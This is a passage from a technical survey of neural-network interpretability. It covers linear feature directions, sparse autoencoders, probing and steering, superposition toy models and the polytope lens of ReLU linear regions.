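| Cat | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| Happy | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

Each reading vector has a dot product of 1 with its own writing vector and 0 with the other, so both probes are perfect. Yet each feature's reading and writing vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, while the two writing vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9 even though their features are unrelated. Garg and colleagues prove that the same construction works for exponentially many features. The probes work because each reading vector is nearly orthogonal to the other features' writing vectors.

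The trick requires long vectors. If all reading and writing vectors have a length close to 1 and the errors are small, each feature's two vectors must be nearly identical, and different features must be nearly orthogonal. In the example, the extra length comes from a component that all writing vectors share, much like the common offset that makes unrelated activations look similar. A high cosine similarity between two feature vectors is therefore poor evidence that the model fails to distinguish the features or treats them as related. An SAE's encoder weights read features and its decoder weights write them, so it also makes little sense to ask which set contains a feature's "true" direction.

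### Atomic features

Any activation can be split into a sum of vectors in many ways. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives conditions that distinguish one of them. The conditions are that every activation is an exact sum of at most K vectors from a dictionary of M, that small sets of dictionary vectors are far from cancelling out, and that inputs cover all combinations of K features richly enough. Under these conditions, no other such dictionary describes all the activations with fewer vectors per input, and one with fewer vectors in total must use at least 2K of them on some inputs.

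In the paper's analogy, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the single word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree standing alone, they would then need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" avoid this, so a concise vocabulary tends to include them.

We don't know the true dictionary or its size, which makes the theorem hard to test directly. The paper's second result, the recovery principle, addresses this by stating that a well-trained SAE that is too small will still find the most common features, provided the same features don't always appear together in the inputs. Larger SAEs should keep those features and add rarer ones. The paper tests three predictions with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on the outputs of two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

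The first prediction is that features persist as SAEs grow. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The second is that SAEs trained on different texts share features. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched across pairs of datasets, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions almost never match this closely. But PCA is an easy baseline to beat, because components that account for similar amounts of variance can rotate freely.

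Researchers had noticed that a broad latent in a small SAE often splits into narrow ones in a larger SAE. The third prediction, which is more surprising, is that the broad latent should return if the SAE grows further. This happened for text beginning with the letter "a". A latent for the letter gave way to latents for prefixes such as "ab" and "ap", then reappeared at the largest sizes. The letter latent did not disappear when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents per input as the largest ones, so the splitting may result mostly from allowing too few.

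These results make it harder to dismiss SAE directions as accidents of a particular training run, but they do not establish that each feature has a single correct direction. For example, if every text about jazz is also about music, we can subtract some of the music vector from the jazz vector and raise the music strength on jazz texts to compensate. This changes neither the activations nor the set of texts on which each feature is active. The paper notes that hierarchies leave the directions undetermined in this way.

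### What probes and interventions have found

Linear probes have succeeded on a wide range of features. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes 2023 work by Marks and Tegmark in which a simple probe separated true statements from false ones across varied topics and datasets. It also cites evidence that concepts related to trustworthiness become linearly separable early in pre-training. Lee and colleagues list successes for features including sentiment, political perspective, the latitude and longitude of places, and the release dates of books.

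How a researcher defines a feature can determine whether a linear probe finds it. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white discs reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues instead probed for which discs belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. A linear probe may therefore fail because the model does not represent the feature linearly, or only because the researcher has chosen the wrong description of it.

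Interventions provide evidence that a model uses a direction. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found an SAE latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it made the model mention the bridge in its answers. One study of six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, found that both probes and steering worked best at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model. Lee and colleagues find this puzzling because the mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to the last layer, while the clearest experimental results usually come from the middle layers. Nobody has a satisfactory explanation for this difference.

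Frequency in the training data seems to partly explain why some relations are linear and others are not. Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to use a single linear function to map the activation for a subject, such as a country, to the activation for its object, such as the country's capital. This worked for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. If frequency does matter, linearity depends partly on the training text and need not hold for every relation a model has learned.

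### When steering vectors fail

In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that adding a behaviour's vector often fails to shift every response the right way, which it should do if the behaviour corresponded to one direction with all the properties above. For many behaviours, a vector that worked on average shifted responses the wrong way on a sizeable share of prompts, and some behaviours hardly changed. The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in two different models.

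Braun looked for geometric measures that predict these failures, using the 2023 model Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviours and attitudes. One set tests for short-sightedness by offering 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. For each question, Braun recorded the activation at layer 13 with the short-sighted answer filled in and again with the patient one, then took the difference. Braun averaged 250 of these differences to get the steering vector, added it to the model's activations on 500 new questions, and measured how far the scores of the two answers moved apart.

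One predictor was how closely the differences agreed in direction. Suppose two questions give the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same average, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the average represents neither difference well. Across the 36 behaviours, those with higher agreement tended to have larger steering effects and fewer prompts on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

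The other predictor was how well the two sets of activations separate along the steering vector. Braun projected them onto that line and computed

d′ = (distance between the two means) / (typical standard deviation within each set)

If the means are at −1 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4 and almost no overlap, while a standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1 and substantial overlap. Higher d′ also predicted larger and more reliable steering effects. Researchers can compute both measures from the training activations before they steer the model.

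Too little data is unlikely to be the main problem, because for most behaviours the vector had nearly stopped changing by 150 examples. Braun concludes that the behaviours that resist steering are not well described by a single direction. The test format may account for part of the result. The activations come from the position of the answer letter, "A" or "B". If the short-sighted answer is "A" in half the questions and "B" in the rest, the difference between the two letters enters with opposite signs in the two halves, like the second coordinate in the example above. This would lower the agreement even if the behaviour had a perfectly consistent direction.

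Braun also built steering vectors from seven types of prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well on average. A successful steering vector is therefore not necessarily *the* direction of a behaviour, because several distinct vectors may have enough of the right component to shift the output.

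### An easy case: the language of a text

Language should suit the hypothesis because it applies to whole passages, has a few clearly distinct values, and can change while the meaning stays roughly the same. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied Park and colleagues' method to all 28 pairings of eight European languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. It estimated each direction from single-token words and their translations.

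For most pairings, the differences between translations aligned with a common direction far better than differences between random words did. The directions found from words also applied to contexts. In Qwen3-4B, the directions involving French or Spanish separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while the male-to-female direction did not. The signal was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish.

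Most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly orthogonal, as random directions in a high-dimensional space would be. The exceptions followed known similarities between languages. For example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French from Spanish. Directions that share a language can overlap even if the languages' own vectors do not. If each language had its own vector, all orthogonal and of equal length, the directions from English to French and from English to German would still have a cosine similarity of 0.5, since both subtract the English vector.

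Language thus passes the reading test but does less well on the writing test. Adding the directions shifted the odds of individual words as expected, but Marinov and colleagues found that it gave only limited control over the text the models generated. Even in a favourable case, then, a direction that reliably reads a feature may be a weak way to change what a model does.

### A hard case: the number three

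Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, studied how 46 image models represent the step from two to three in pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. They distinguish three meanings of "linear". In the weakest, a flat boundary separates the activations for two from those for three. In the second, going from two to three always moves the activation in the same direction, but possibly by different amounts. In the strongest, it always adds the same vector.

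They tested the middle one. No photograph of two fingers has an exact counterpart with three, so they paired the images to make the activations in each pair as close as possible. They then measured the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average difference, and compared it with the result for random pairs.

Within a single type of image, all 46 models had a consistent direction. This is fairly easy to achieve, because the differences tend to agree whenever the average activation for two is clearly different from the average for three. Across types, the direction beat the random baseline in only 46.9 per cent of tests. In a model trained to classify images, the average similarity was 0.45 to 0.59 within a type and at most 0.05 between types. SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text, had higher similarities, at 0.65 to 0.86 within types and 0.17 to 0.54 between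 them. In general, models with more consistent directions within types also had more similar directions across types.

A probe might not reveal this fragmentation. Suppose going from two to three adds (1, 0) for digits and (0, 1) for fingers. The output of the probe (1, 1) rises by 1 in both cases, so it might read the number correctly from either kind of image. But no single vector turns two into three for both, and adding (1, 0) to the activation for a finger image would only move it outside the values it normally takes.

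For a quantity, the formula at the start of this section requires more than a shared step. If the value is the length along one direction, the steps from one to two, two to three and three to four must all be parallel and equally long. Each step could have a consistent direction that differs slightly from the direction of the next step, and the numbers would then lie on a curve.

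## Superposition: polytopes formed by the feature vectors themselves

The linear representation hypothesis does not restrict the angles between feature vectors. A network with more features than dimensions could give the features random directions, which overlap very little in a wide layer, or training could arrange their vectors in a regular pattern. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found regular patterns in very small networks, where the tips of the feature vectors formed the corners of triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

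These polytopes describe the feature vectors, not the activations. Suppose five feature vectors of length 1 form a regular pentagon, and two neighbouring features are both fully active. The activation is the sum of their two vectors, which lies 1.62 from the centre, well outside the pentagon.

### The toy model

The input x is a list of invented feature strengths. Each entry is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into a shorter activation h = Wx, then tries to rebuild the list with the same matrix:

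x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is feature i's vector, wᵢ. The activation is therefore a weighted sum of feature vectors, as the hypothesis requires, and each feature's vector also serves as its probe. The vector b adds a learned bias to each reading. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. Because the researchers invent the features, they can look up every feature vector in W instead of estimating it with an SAE.

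Elhage and colleagues compared this network with one that lacks the ReLU. The network without the ReLU behaves like PCA and never stores more features than it has dimensions. The network with the ReLU does the same when the features are active most of the time. As the features become active less often, it starts to store extra ones by letting their vectors overlap.

### Why overlap pays when features are rare

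*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The network could store the first feature and always output 0 for the second. Its squared error is then 1 when the second feature is active and 0 otherwise, so the average is p.

Alternatively, the network could give the features the opposite vectors 1 and −1. If only the first feature is active, h is 1 and the two readings are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the reconstruction is exact. Without the ReLU, the −1 would be as large an error as missing a feature. The reconstruction is also exact if only the second feature is active. If both are active, they cancel, so h is 0 and the network outputs 0 for both, for a squared error of 2. This happens with probability p², so the average error is 2p².

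If p is 0.05, sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for dropping a feature. Sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2, or below 1/3 if the network uses a bias to guess the dropped feature's average value. Rarity helps because the ReLU removes the errors that occur when only one feature is active and leaves only those that occur when both are active. A linear decoder cannot remove the first kind, so with the same pair of vectors it explains at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

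Three features fit into a plane similarly, with their vectors 120 degrees apart. Each pair has a dot product of −0.5, so a single fully active feature produces the readings 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU again makes the reconstruction exact. If two features are fully active, each gets a reading of 0.5. If all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

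With five features in a plane, some of the overlaps are positive. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, each vector has a dot product of 0.309 with its two neighbours and −0.809 with the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a negative bias can also remove the values of 0.309. If every bias is −0.447 and every vector has length 1.20, a fully active feature gives an output of 1 and its neighbours give 0. However, the same bias distorts weaker features, so a strength of 0.5 gives an output of 0.28 and anything below 0.31 gives 0. Trained networks have a slight negative bias and slightly longer vectors, as a compromise between interference and distortion.

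When features are very rare, most non-empty inputs have only one active feature. For a feature of strength 1 and no bias, the error on such an input is

(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + the sum of ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all other features j

The first term penalizes representing the feature too weakly, and the second penalizes interference. If every vector has length 1, only the interference term remains, and reducing it pushes the vectors apart. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of finding how mutually repelling charges arrange themselves on a sphere. Unlike the charges, vectors more than 90 degrees apart don't repel each other, because of the ReLU. In d dimensions, at most 2d vectors can all be at least 90 degrees apart, and d pairs of opposite vectors along orthogonal axes reach this limit.

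### Dimensions per feature

To measure how much of the space a feature takes up, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / the sum of (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)² over all features j, including i

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one. A feature orthogonal to all others has a dimensionality of 1. For the unit pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2·0.309² + 2·0.809² = 2.5, so each feature gets 1/2.5, or 2/5 of a dimension. The five features together account for the two dimensions of the plane. The same calculation gives the other values that appeared in trained networks:

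| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair (two opposite vectors) | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

These shapes come from networks with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, trained at many levels of sparsity. The features' dimensionalities clustered at the fractions in the table, and antipodal pairs were common over a wide range of sparsity. The features divide the space into small orthogonal subspaces, each with its own shape, instead of forming one large polytope in 30 dimensions. For instance, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle plus an antipodal pair perpendicular to it. Each feature in the triangle then has 2/3 of a dimension, each feature in the pair has 1/2, and the two groups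 don't interfere with each other.

### The spectral account

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, offer a more general explanation of these fractions. They study the frame operator,

F = WWᵀ

which records how much squared length the feature vectors have in total along each direction of the hidden space. Relabelling the features does not change it. For the triangle and perpendicular pair, F is a diagonal matrix with entries 1.5, 1.5 and 2. These are its eigenvalues, and with unit vectors they equal the number of features per dimension in each part of the space. Their reciprocals are the dimensionalities, 2/3 and 1/2.

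In general, a feature vector may be spread over parts of the space with different eigenvalues λ. Its dimensionality is then |wᵢ|² divided by the average λ, weighted by the share of the vector's squared length in each part. If the feature vectors span the space, |wᵢ|² times the same weighted average of 1/λ sums to the number of dimensions d over all features. The average of 1/λ is at least 1 divided by the average λ, so the dimensionalities sum to at most d. They sum to exactly d only if each feature vector lies entirely in a part of the space with a single eigenvalue. The features then divide into orthogonal groups that don't interfere with each other, and the vectors in each group together spread their squared length evenly over the group's subspace.

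In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features and 16 to 512 hidden dimensions, Ivanov and colleagues found that the features' dimensionalities summed to nearly d, the number of hidden dimensions. This is less impressive for narrow networks, because 1,024 random unit vectors in 16 dimensions already give a sum of about 15.8. In 512 dimensions, random vectors give only about 342, so the result for wide networks is better evidence that training organises the features. Even a sum of exactly d would not guarantee a regular polytope, because other arrangements also spread their length evenly across all directions. For example, two perpendicular pairs of unit vectors in a plane do this at any angle between the pairs.

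We also cannot determine from the frame operator whether the features in a shape are related. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish structural interference, where features share a subspace because they are related, from incidental interference, where unrelated features share one only to save room. Their example of structural interference is a triangle for rock, paper and scissors, but three unrelated features form an identical triangle in the toy model.

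### What the regular shapes depend on

The features in the main experiments are independent, equally important and equally sparse, so they are interchangeable. Their strengths are never negative, so the ReLU can safely discard negative readings. The network only has to copy its input, so it gains nothing from an arrangement that would make later computation easier. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the geometry seems "too elegant to be true" and is probably at least partly peculiar to their model.

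*Toy Models of Superposition* varies the frequency of one of five features whose vectors form a pentagon. The other vectors move away from the feature's vector as it becomes more frequent, and it takes up less room as it becomes rarer. If it becomes rare enough, the network stops representing it, and the other four vectors abruptly rearrange into two antipodal pairs. Clean results in two dimensions required training each network several times and keeping the run with the lowest error, so a single training run may well produce a less regular arrangement.

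The geometry also depends on the training objective. Shi and colleagues describe a model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022) whose quadratic objective favours one large block of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU model forms small polytopes. In the quadratic model, features share dimensions only if the kurtosis of their strengths exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. Below 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or none.

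Correlation between features causes the largest departures from regular shapes. When Elhage and colleagues made groups of features active together, the network represented them with orthogonal vectors if it had room. With less room, it placed the vectors side by side, and with even less, it merged them into a single vector for the features' sum. Features that never occurred together tended to have opposite vectors. These experiments used a few simple groups, and the correlations in real text are much more complex.

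### From invented features to words

In 2024, Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argued that the standard account of superposition cannot explain how feature vectors are arranged in language models. The vectors for the days of the week lie on a circle in the correct order, and plots of SAE latents group related topics together. If vectors overlapped only because a model has more features than dimensions, the overlaps should carry little meaning.

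In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trace much of this structure to correlations. They kept the toy autoencoder but replaced the invented features with the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common function words. Each input is a list representing 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a 1 for each word that appears in them and a 0 for each word that doesn't, ignoring order and repetition. They trained the autoencoder on about 1.6 million such lists. They call this set-up Bag-of-Words Superposition, or BOWS.

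The reconstruction of word i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|²xᵢ + the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ over the other words j + bᵢ)

This is the toy model's equation written out for one entry. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If words occur independently, the interference is noise, and the best a network can do is keep it small and filter out what remains. If they don't, the interference may contain useful information.

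Suppose two words always appear together, and the network gives both the same vector, of length 0.71. When they appear, each word's own signal contributes 0.5 and interference from the other word adds 0.5, so both words read as 1. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. It relies on the correlation, because if one word appeared alone, both it and its missing partner would read as 0.5.

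The same thing happens with many words. Without a ReLU, the best solution is for WᵀW to project the input onto the d directions of greatest variance, as PCA does. If the inputs vary only within those d directions, the reconstruction is exact (once we subtract the average input), and the interference on word i equals (1 − |wᵢ|²)xᵢ, the part of the signal that its own vector does not reconstruct. Real text fits only approximately into a small number of directions, so some error remains. The ReLU and a negative bias can then suppress much of this error, so the same network can use both constructive interference and filtering.

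### Tight bottlenecks and weight decay

Constructive interference also needs shorter vectors than filtering does. Filtering requires each represented word to have a vector of length about 1, so the squared lengths sum to roughly the number of words represented. For a projection onto d directions, they sum to d. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the totals are 10,000 and 200. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, therefore favours the projection, as does a tight bottleneck (a hidden layer much narrower than the input). The argument also depends on the correlations, because a network could equally keep the total at 200 by representing 200 words well and dropping the rest.

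An experiment with twelve artificial features shows both solutions. The features were correlated in a cycle, like the months of the year, so neighbours often occurred together. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU network placed the twelve vectors in a circle, as PCA would. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in antipodal pairs, as in the original toy model. Six is the smallest number of dimensions in which twelve vectors can all be at least 90 degrees apart. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own dimension.

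With real text and 200 hidden dimensions, the word vectors formed clusters for categories such as sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. PCA on the month entries of the input data alone gave the same circle, because January appears near February and December more often than near August. The month vectors overlapped, yet a decoder without a ReLU explained 98 per cent of the variance in whether each month was present. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition.

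The word "Christmas" shows how the mechanisms combine. When it is the only word in the input, its reconstructed value is only 0.2. Related words such as "December" raise this towards 1. Interference improved the reconstruction of "Christmas" in 81 per cent of the test inputs that contained it. If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, which is appropriate because the text could be about any time of year. When seasonal words appear without "Christmas", the ReLU and negative bias usually keep its value at zero.

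Most words did not behave like the months. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could adequately read only the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. A word counted as adequately read if the decoder recovered half of its variance, and the remaining words, more than half of the vocabulary, presumably fell below that threshold. Even poorly reconstructed words appeared in sensible clusters, so a word's meaningful position does not show that the network represents it accurately. The position may reflect little more than which other words it tends to appear with.

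These results resolve part of Apollo Research's objection, since the order of the months follows from how often pairs of months occur together. They also make a circle or cluster weaker evidence of sophisticated internal structure, because an autoencoder given no information about word order produces both. Regular polytopes remain possible, but the results show that they are one solution among several, suited to features that are rare and unrelated.

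The effect of weight decay seems to contradict Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), who trained a similar toy model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* and found that weight decay *reduced* superposition. Two differences probably explain this. Their features were independent, so the network had no correlations to exploit, and shrinking the weights caused it to drop rare features. They also counted a feature as represented only if its vector was longer than 0.5. A projection of 10,000 words onto 200 dimensions gives vectors with a typical length of 0.14, so few of the words would count as represented.

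### Presence-coding and value-coding features

Correlations cannot explain every circle. Networks trained to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, also arrange the numbers in circles, even though no number is correlated with any other in the training data. Prieto and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of feature.

A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. The vectors for different words don't need any particular arrangement, so a pattern among them must come from correlations and limited space. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as latitude, that a linear probe can read as a number. If a network stores latitude and longitude this way, plotting the two readings for many cities produces a map. If it stores the sine and cosine of an angle, plotting them for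 many angles produces a circle. These shapes don't require superposition, because two quantities fit into two dimensions.

To test this, Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so there was no co-occurrence pattern to copy. A linear probe trained on some of the cities explained 98 per cent of the variance in the coordinates of others. When they kept only the part of each city's vector that encoded its coordinates and replaced the rest with an average, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent. Removing the coordinates instead reduced it to 22 per cent. In the addition network, keeping only the sines and cosines left 94 per cent accuracy, while removing them left 3 per cent.

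They suggest checking whether a shape matches the co-occurrence pattern in the data. If it doesn't match, as with the map, the shape probably comes from the task. A match is harder to interpret. Months that are close in the calendar occur together in text, but a language model may also need to compute which month is three months after November. The same circle could begin as a by-product of compression and later be used in that calculation, so only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

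### Evidence from trained language models

For language models, the evidence that feature vectors overlap is much stronger than the evidence that they form regular polytopes. In most of the models studied, the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens but the residual stream has at most a few thousand dimensions, so the unembedding vectors cannot all be orthogonal. Liu and colleagues measured these vectors in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) and found that the average squared cosine similarity between two tokens' vectors was roughly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

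They take this as a sign of strong superposition and use it to explain why larger models have lower loss. But it can't show whether the vectors form polytopes, since random vectors also have an average squared similarity of 1/d. For a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, the most evenly spread arrangement would lower this average by only about 1.5 per cent. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurement also treats each token as a feature and covers only the output layer.

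Some SAE latents form nearly opposite pairs, which looks more like the toy model. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents in Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. Most of those active on over 30 per cent of tokens had a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors. When the researchers removed the subspace of these frequent latents from Gemma's activations and trained a new SAE, almost no frequent latents appeared, so the directions belong to the model and not just to the SAE.

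However, these pairs have a different explanation from the antipodal pairs in the toy model, where two unrelated features share a line because they are rarely active. The latents in Gemma are active often, and the two in a pair seem to represent opposite ends of one signal. The SAE needs two latents to describe a line along which activations vary in both directions, because a latent cannot have a negative strength.

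Researchers have also found clusters of related features and circles of weekdays and months in language models, which fit the BOWS results better than they fit the original polytopes. Prieto and colleagues reproduced the clusters and the month circle in a small transformer, but they trained it to list the words it had seen so far rather than predict the next one. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues report regular polytopes in toy models, but describe curved arrangements and concepts that take up several dimensions in language models. Ivanov and colleagues derive the division into separate groups from the condition that the dimensionalities sum to d, which they have verified only in toy models.

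Nobody has a complete list of a language model's true features, so any search for polytopes has to start from estimates such as SAE latents. The toy model predicts that the search should look for small groups of features that have fixed negative similarities to each other, such as −0.5 in a triangle, and are orthogonal to everything outside the group.

Overlap may also help a network generalise, a benefit that none of these autoencoders can show. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 1986 argument for this from Hinton and colleagues. If the vectors for "dog" and "wolf" overlap, whatever later layers learn about one applies partly to the other. In BOWS, the overlap between the months fades as the hidden layer widens and each month gets its own direction. If generalisation is the reason for the overlap in language models, related features should stay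 close together even when there are enough dimensions to separate them.

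## Linear regions: polytopes cut out by a network's nonlinear units

The polytopes in the toy models of superposition have feature vectors at their corners. A network with ReLU neurons also divides its activation space into polytopes of a different kind, called linear regions, whatever its features are. Two activations are in the same region if they switch on the same neurons in the later layers. Within a region, those layers act as one affine map, multiplying the activation by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector.

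### How neurons cut the space

Suppose two ReLU neurons read a two-dimensional activation (x₁, x₂), and the network adds their outputs:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The first neuron switches on along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 and the second along the line x₁ = x₂. The lines cross at (0.5, 0.5) and divide the plane into four regions, each with its own formula for y. Writing 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off gives each region a label, called its spline code:

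| Spline code | Region | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | x₁ + x₂ < 1 and x₁ < x₂ | 0 |
| 01 | x₁ + x₂ < 1 and x₁ > x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
| 10 | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ < x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| 11 | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | 2x₁ − 1 |

The point (0.4, 0.2) has the code 01 and gives an output of 0.2. Tripling it gives (1.2, 0.6), which has the code 11 and an output of 1.4, whereas a linear map would have given 0.6. Both activations have the same direction, but the first neuron switches on when the first point is scaled by more than 5/3.

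Neurons in later layers cut the same plane along bent lines. Suppose a third neuron takes y − 0.5 as its input. It switches on at y = 0.5, which is the line x₁ − x₂ = 0.5 in region 01, the line x₁ = 0.75 in region 11 and the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 in region 10. These pieces join into one boundary with two corners. In region 00, y is always 0, so the third neuron never switches on. The three neurons therefore produce seven regions, one fewer than the eight possible combinations of on and off. Each region is still convex, because its sides are straight and the boundary bends only where it crosses between regions made by the first two neurons.

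In a network of any depth, the matrix for a region is a product of the weight matrices with the inactive neurons deleted:

A = W_L Γ_{L−1} W_{L−1} … Γ₁ W₁

Here each Γ is a diagonal matrix holding one layer's part of the spline code. The codes of neighbouring regions normally differ in one neuron's entry, so their maps differ only by what that neuron contributes. In the example, crossing from 01 to 11 changes the slope of y from (1, −1) to (2, 0), and the difference, (1, 1), is the first neuron's weight vector. The number of entries in which two codes differ is their Hamming distance, and regions with a small Hamming distance between their codes tend to have similar maps, as long as no single neuron has very large weights.

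### The case against directions as the basic unit

In September 2022, Black and colleagues at the AI company Conjecture proposed these regions as the basic objects for explaining a network, an approach they called the polytope lens. They had two objections to using directions for this purpose.

The first concerns superposition, where ReLU thresholds keep overlapping features from activating each other. Suppose one neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both are active, a later car neuron can pass its threshold while the neurons for cats and dumbbells stay below theirs. A description using only directions leaves out these thresholds. A complete dictionary of feature vectors would not be enough either, because each combination of active features produces its own pattern of interference, and that pattern determines which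 later neurons activate.

Black and colleagues' second complaint is that scaling up an activation can change how the network classifies an image. If length stands for strength, scaling should only strengthen the features already present. But when they multiplied InceptionV1's hidden activations for a picture of a cougar by a large enough number, the network classified it as a cheetah. A defender of directions can reply that such activations are far outside the normal range. Black and colleagues agree, but point out that the linear representation hypothesis gives no way to tell where that range ends.

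They wanted to keep directions. Within a single region, the network is affine and the two views coincide. They proposed that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar maps, so a direction has a reliable meaning locally but not necessarily everywhere. They derived three predictions from this.

### Clusters of activations and of spline codes

The first prediction is that a direction with several meanings passes through several regions that each have one meaning. To look for such regions, Black and colleagues collected activations from InceptionV1 and from the MLP layers of GPT-2 small, then grouped them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds densely packed sets of points. Sharkey, one of the two lead authors, later explained that they sampled six tokens from each passage of 1,024 and skipped the first 100, which also excluded the attention sinks at the start of a text. They then clustered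 the activations of all 3,072 hidden neurons together.

Most of the clusters had a single recognisable meaning. Some in InceptionV1 corresponded to particular kinds of animal, and some in the later layers of GPT-2 small corresponded to DNA sequences or specific emotional states.

They then replaced each activation with its spline code and clustered the codes by Hamming distance, which also gave coherent groups. One early cluster contained "http" and "https", while later ones contained decimal points, references to figures and tables, spans of time, or terms for groups of patients in medical trials. Black and colleagues found this mildly surprising, because a code records only which neurons are on and not how strongly. But each entry in the code corresponds to an inequality that the activation satisfies, and thousands of these inequalities together confine the activation to a small part of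 the space.

This is fairly weak evidence for the polytope lens. Small neighbourhoods would have consistent meanings in any network that treats similar inputs similarly, including one whose features are all directions. Black and colleagues judged the clusters by reading examples from them and did not compare them with clusters from an untrained network. A stronger test would take one direction with several meanings and check whether different distances along it, considered alone, correspond to different meanings.

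Clustering also assigns each activation to only one group, like an SAE that can activate only one latent at a time. A photograph of a duck on a sunny day would fall into a cluster for sunny ducks, and the duck and the sunshine would not be represented separately. Black and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested looking for overlapping components in the spline codes instead, but they did not have a method for doing so.

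Black and colleagues tested directions by applying non-negative matrix factorisation to the activations of the fourth layer of GPT-2 small. This method approximates a table of non-negative numbers using a small number of non-negative components, in this case 64, each of which gives a direction. For each direction, they took the activations most closely aligned with it and checked which spline-code clusters these came from. The directions were largely consistent in meaning, and the same procedure found consistent directions in InceptionV1. If the strong form of the polytope lens were right, such directions would be expected to change meaning as they cross region boundaries. Black and colleagues concluded that at least some features correspond to directions that hold across all the regions of a layer.

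### Boundaries between classes

The second prediction is that training puts more region boundaries between inputs with different meanings than between similar ones. One reason to expect this is that thresholds have to separate overlapping features. The other is that classes often start out in an arrangement that no flat boundary can divide. No affine map can change that, but ReLU neurons can fold the space until a flat boundary can separate the classes.

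However, the folds don't have to lie between the classes. Suppose one class has points at −2 and 2 on a line and the other has a point at 0. The function ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x, makes the classes linearly separable, but its only fold is at 0, where the second class lies. The prediction is therefore an empirical claim, not a consequence of the mathematics.

Black and colleagues tested it on pairs of images in InceptionV1. For each pair, they computed

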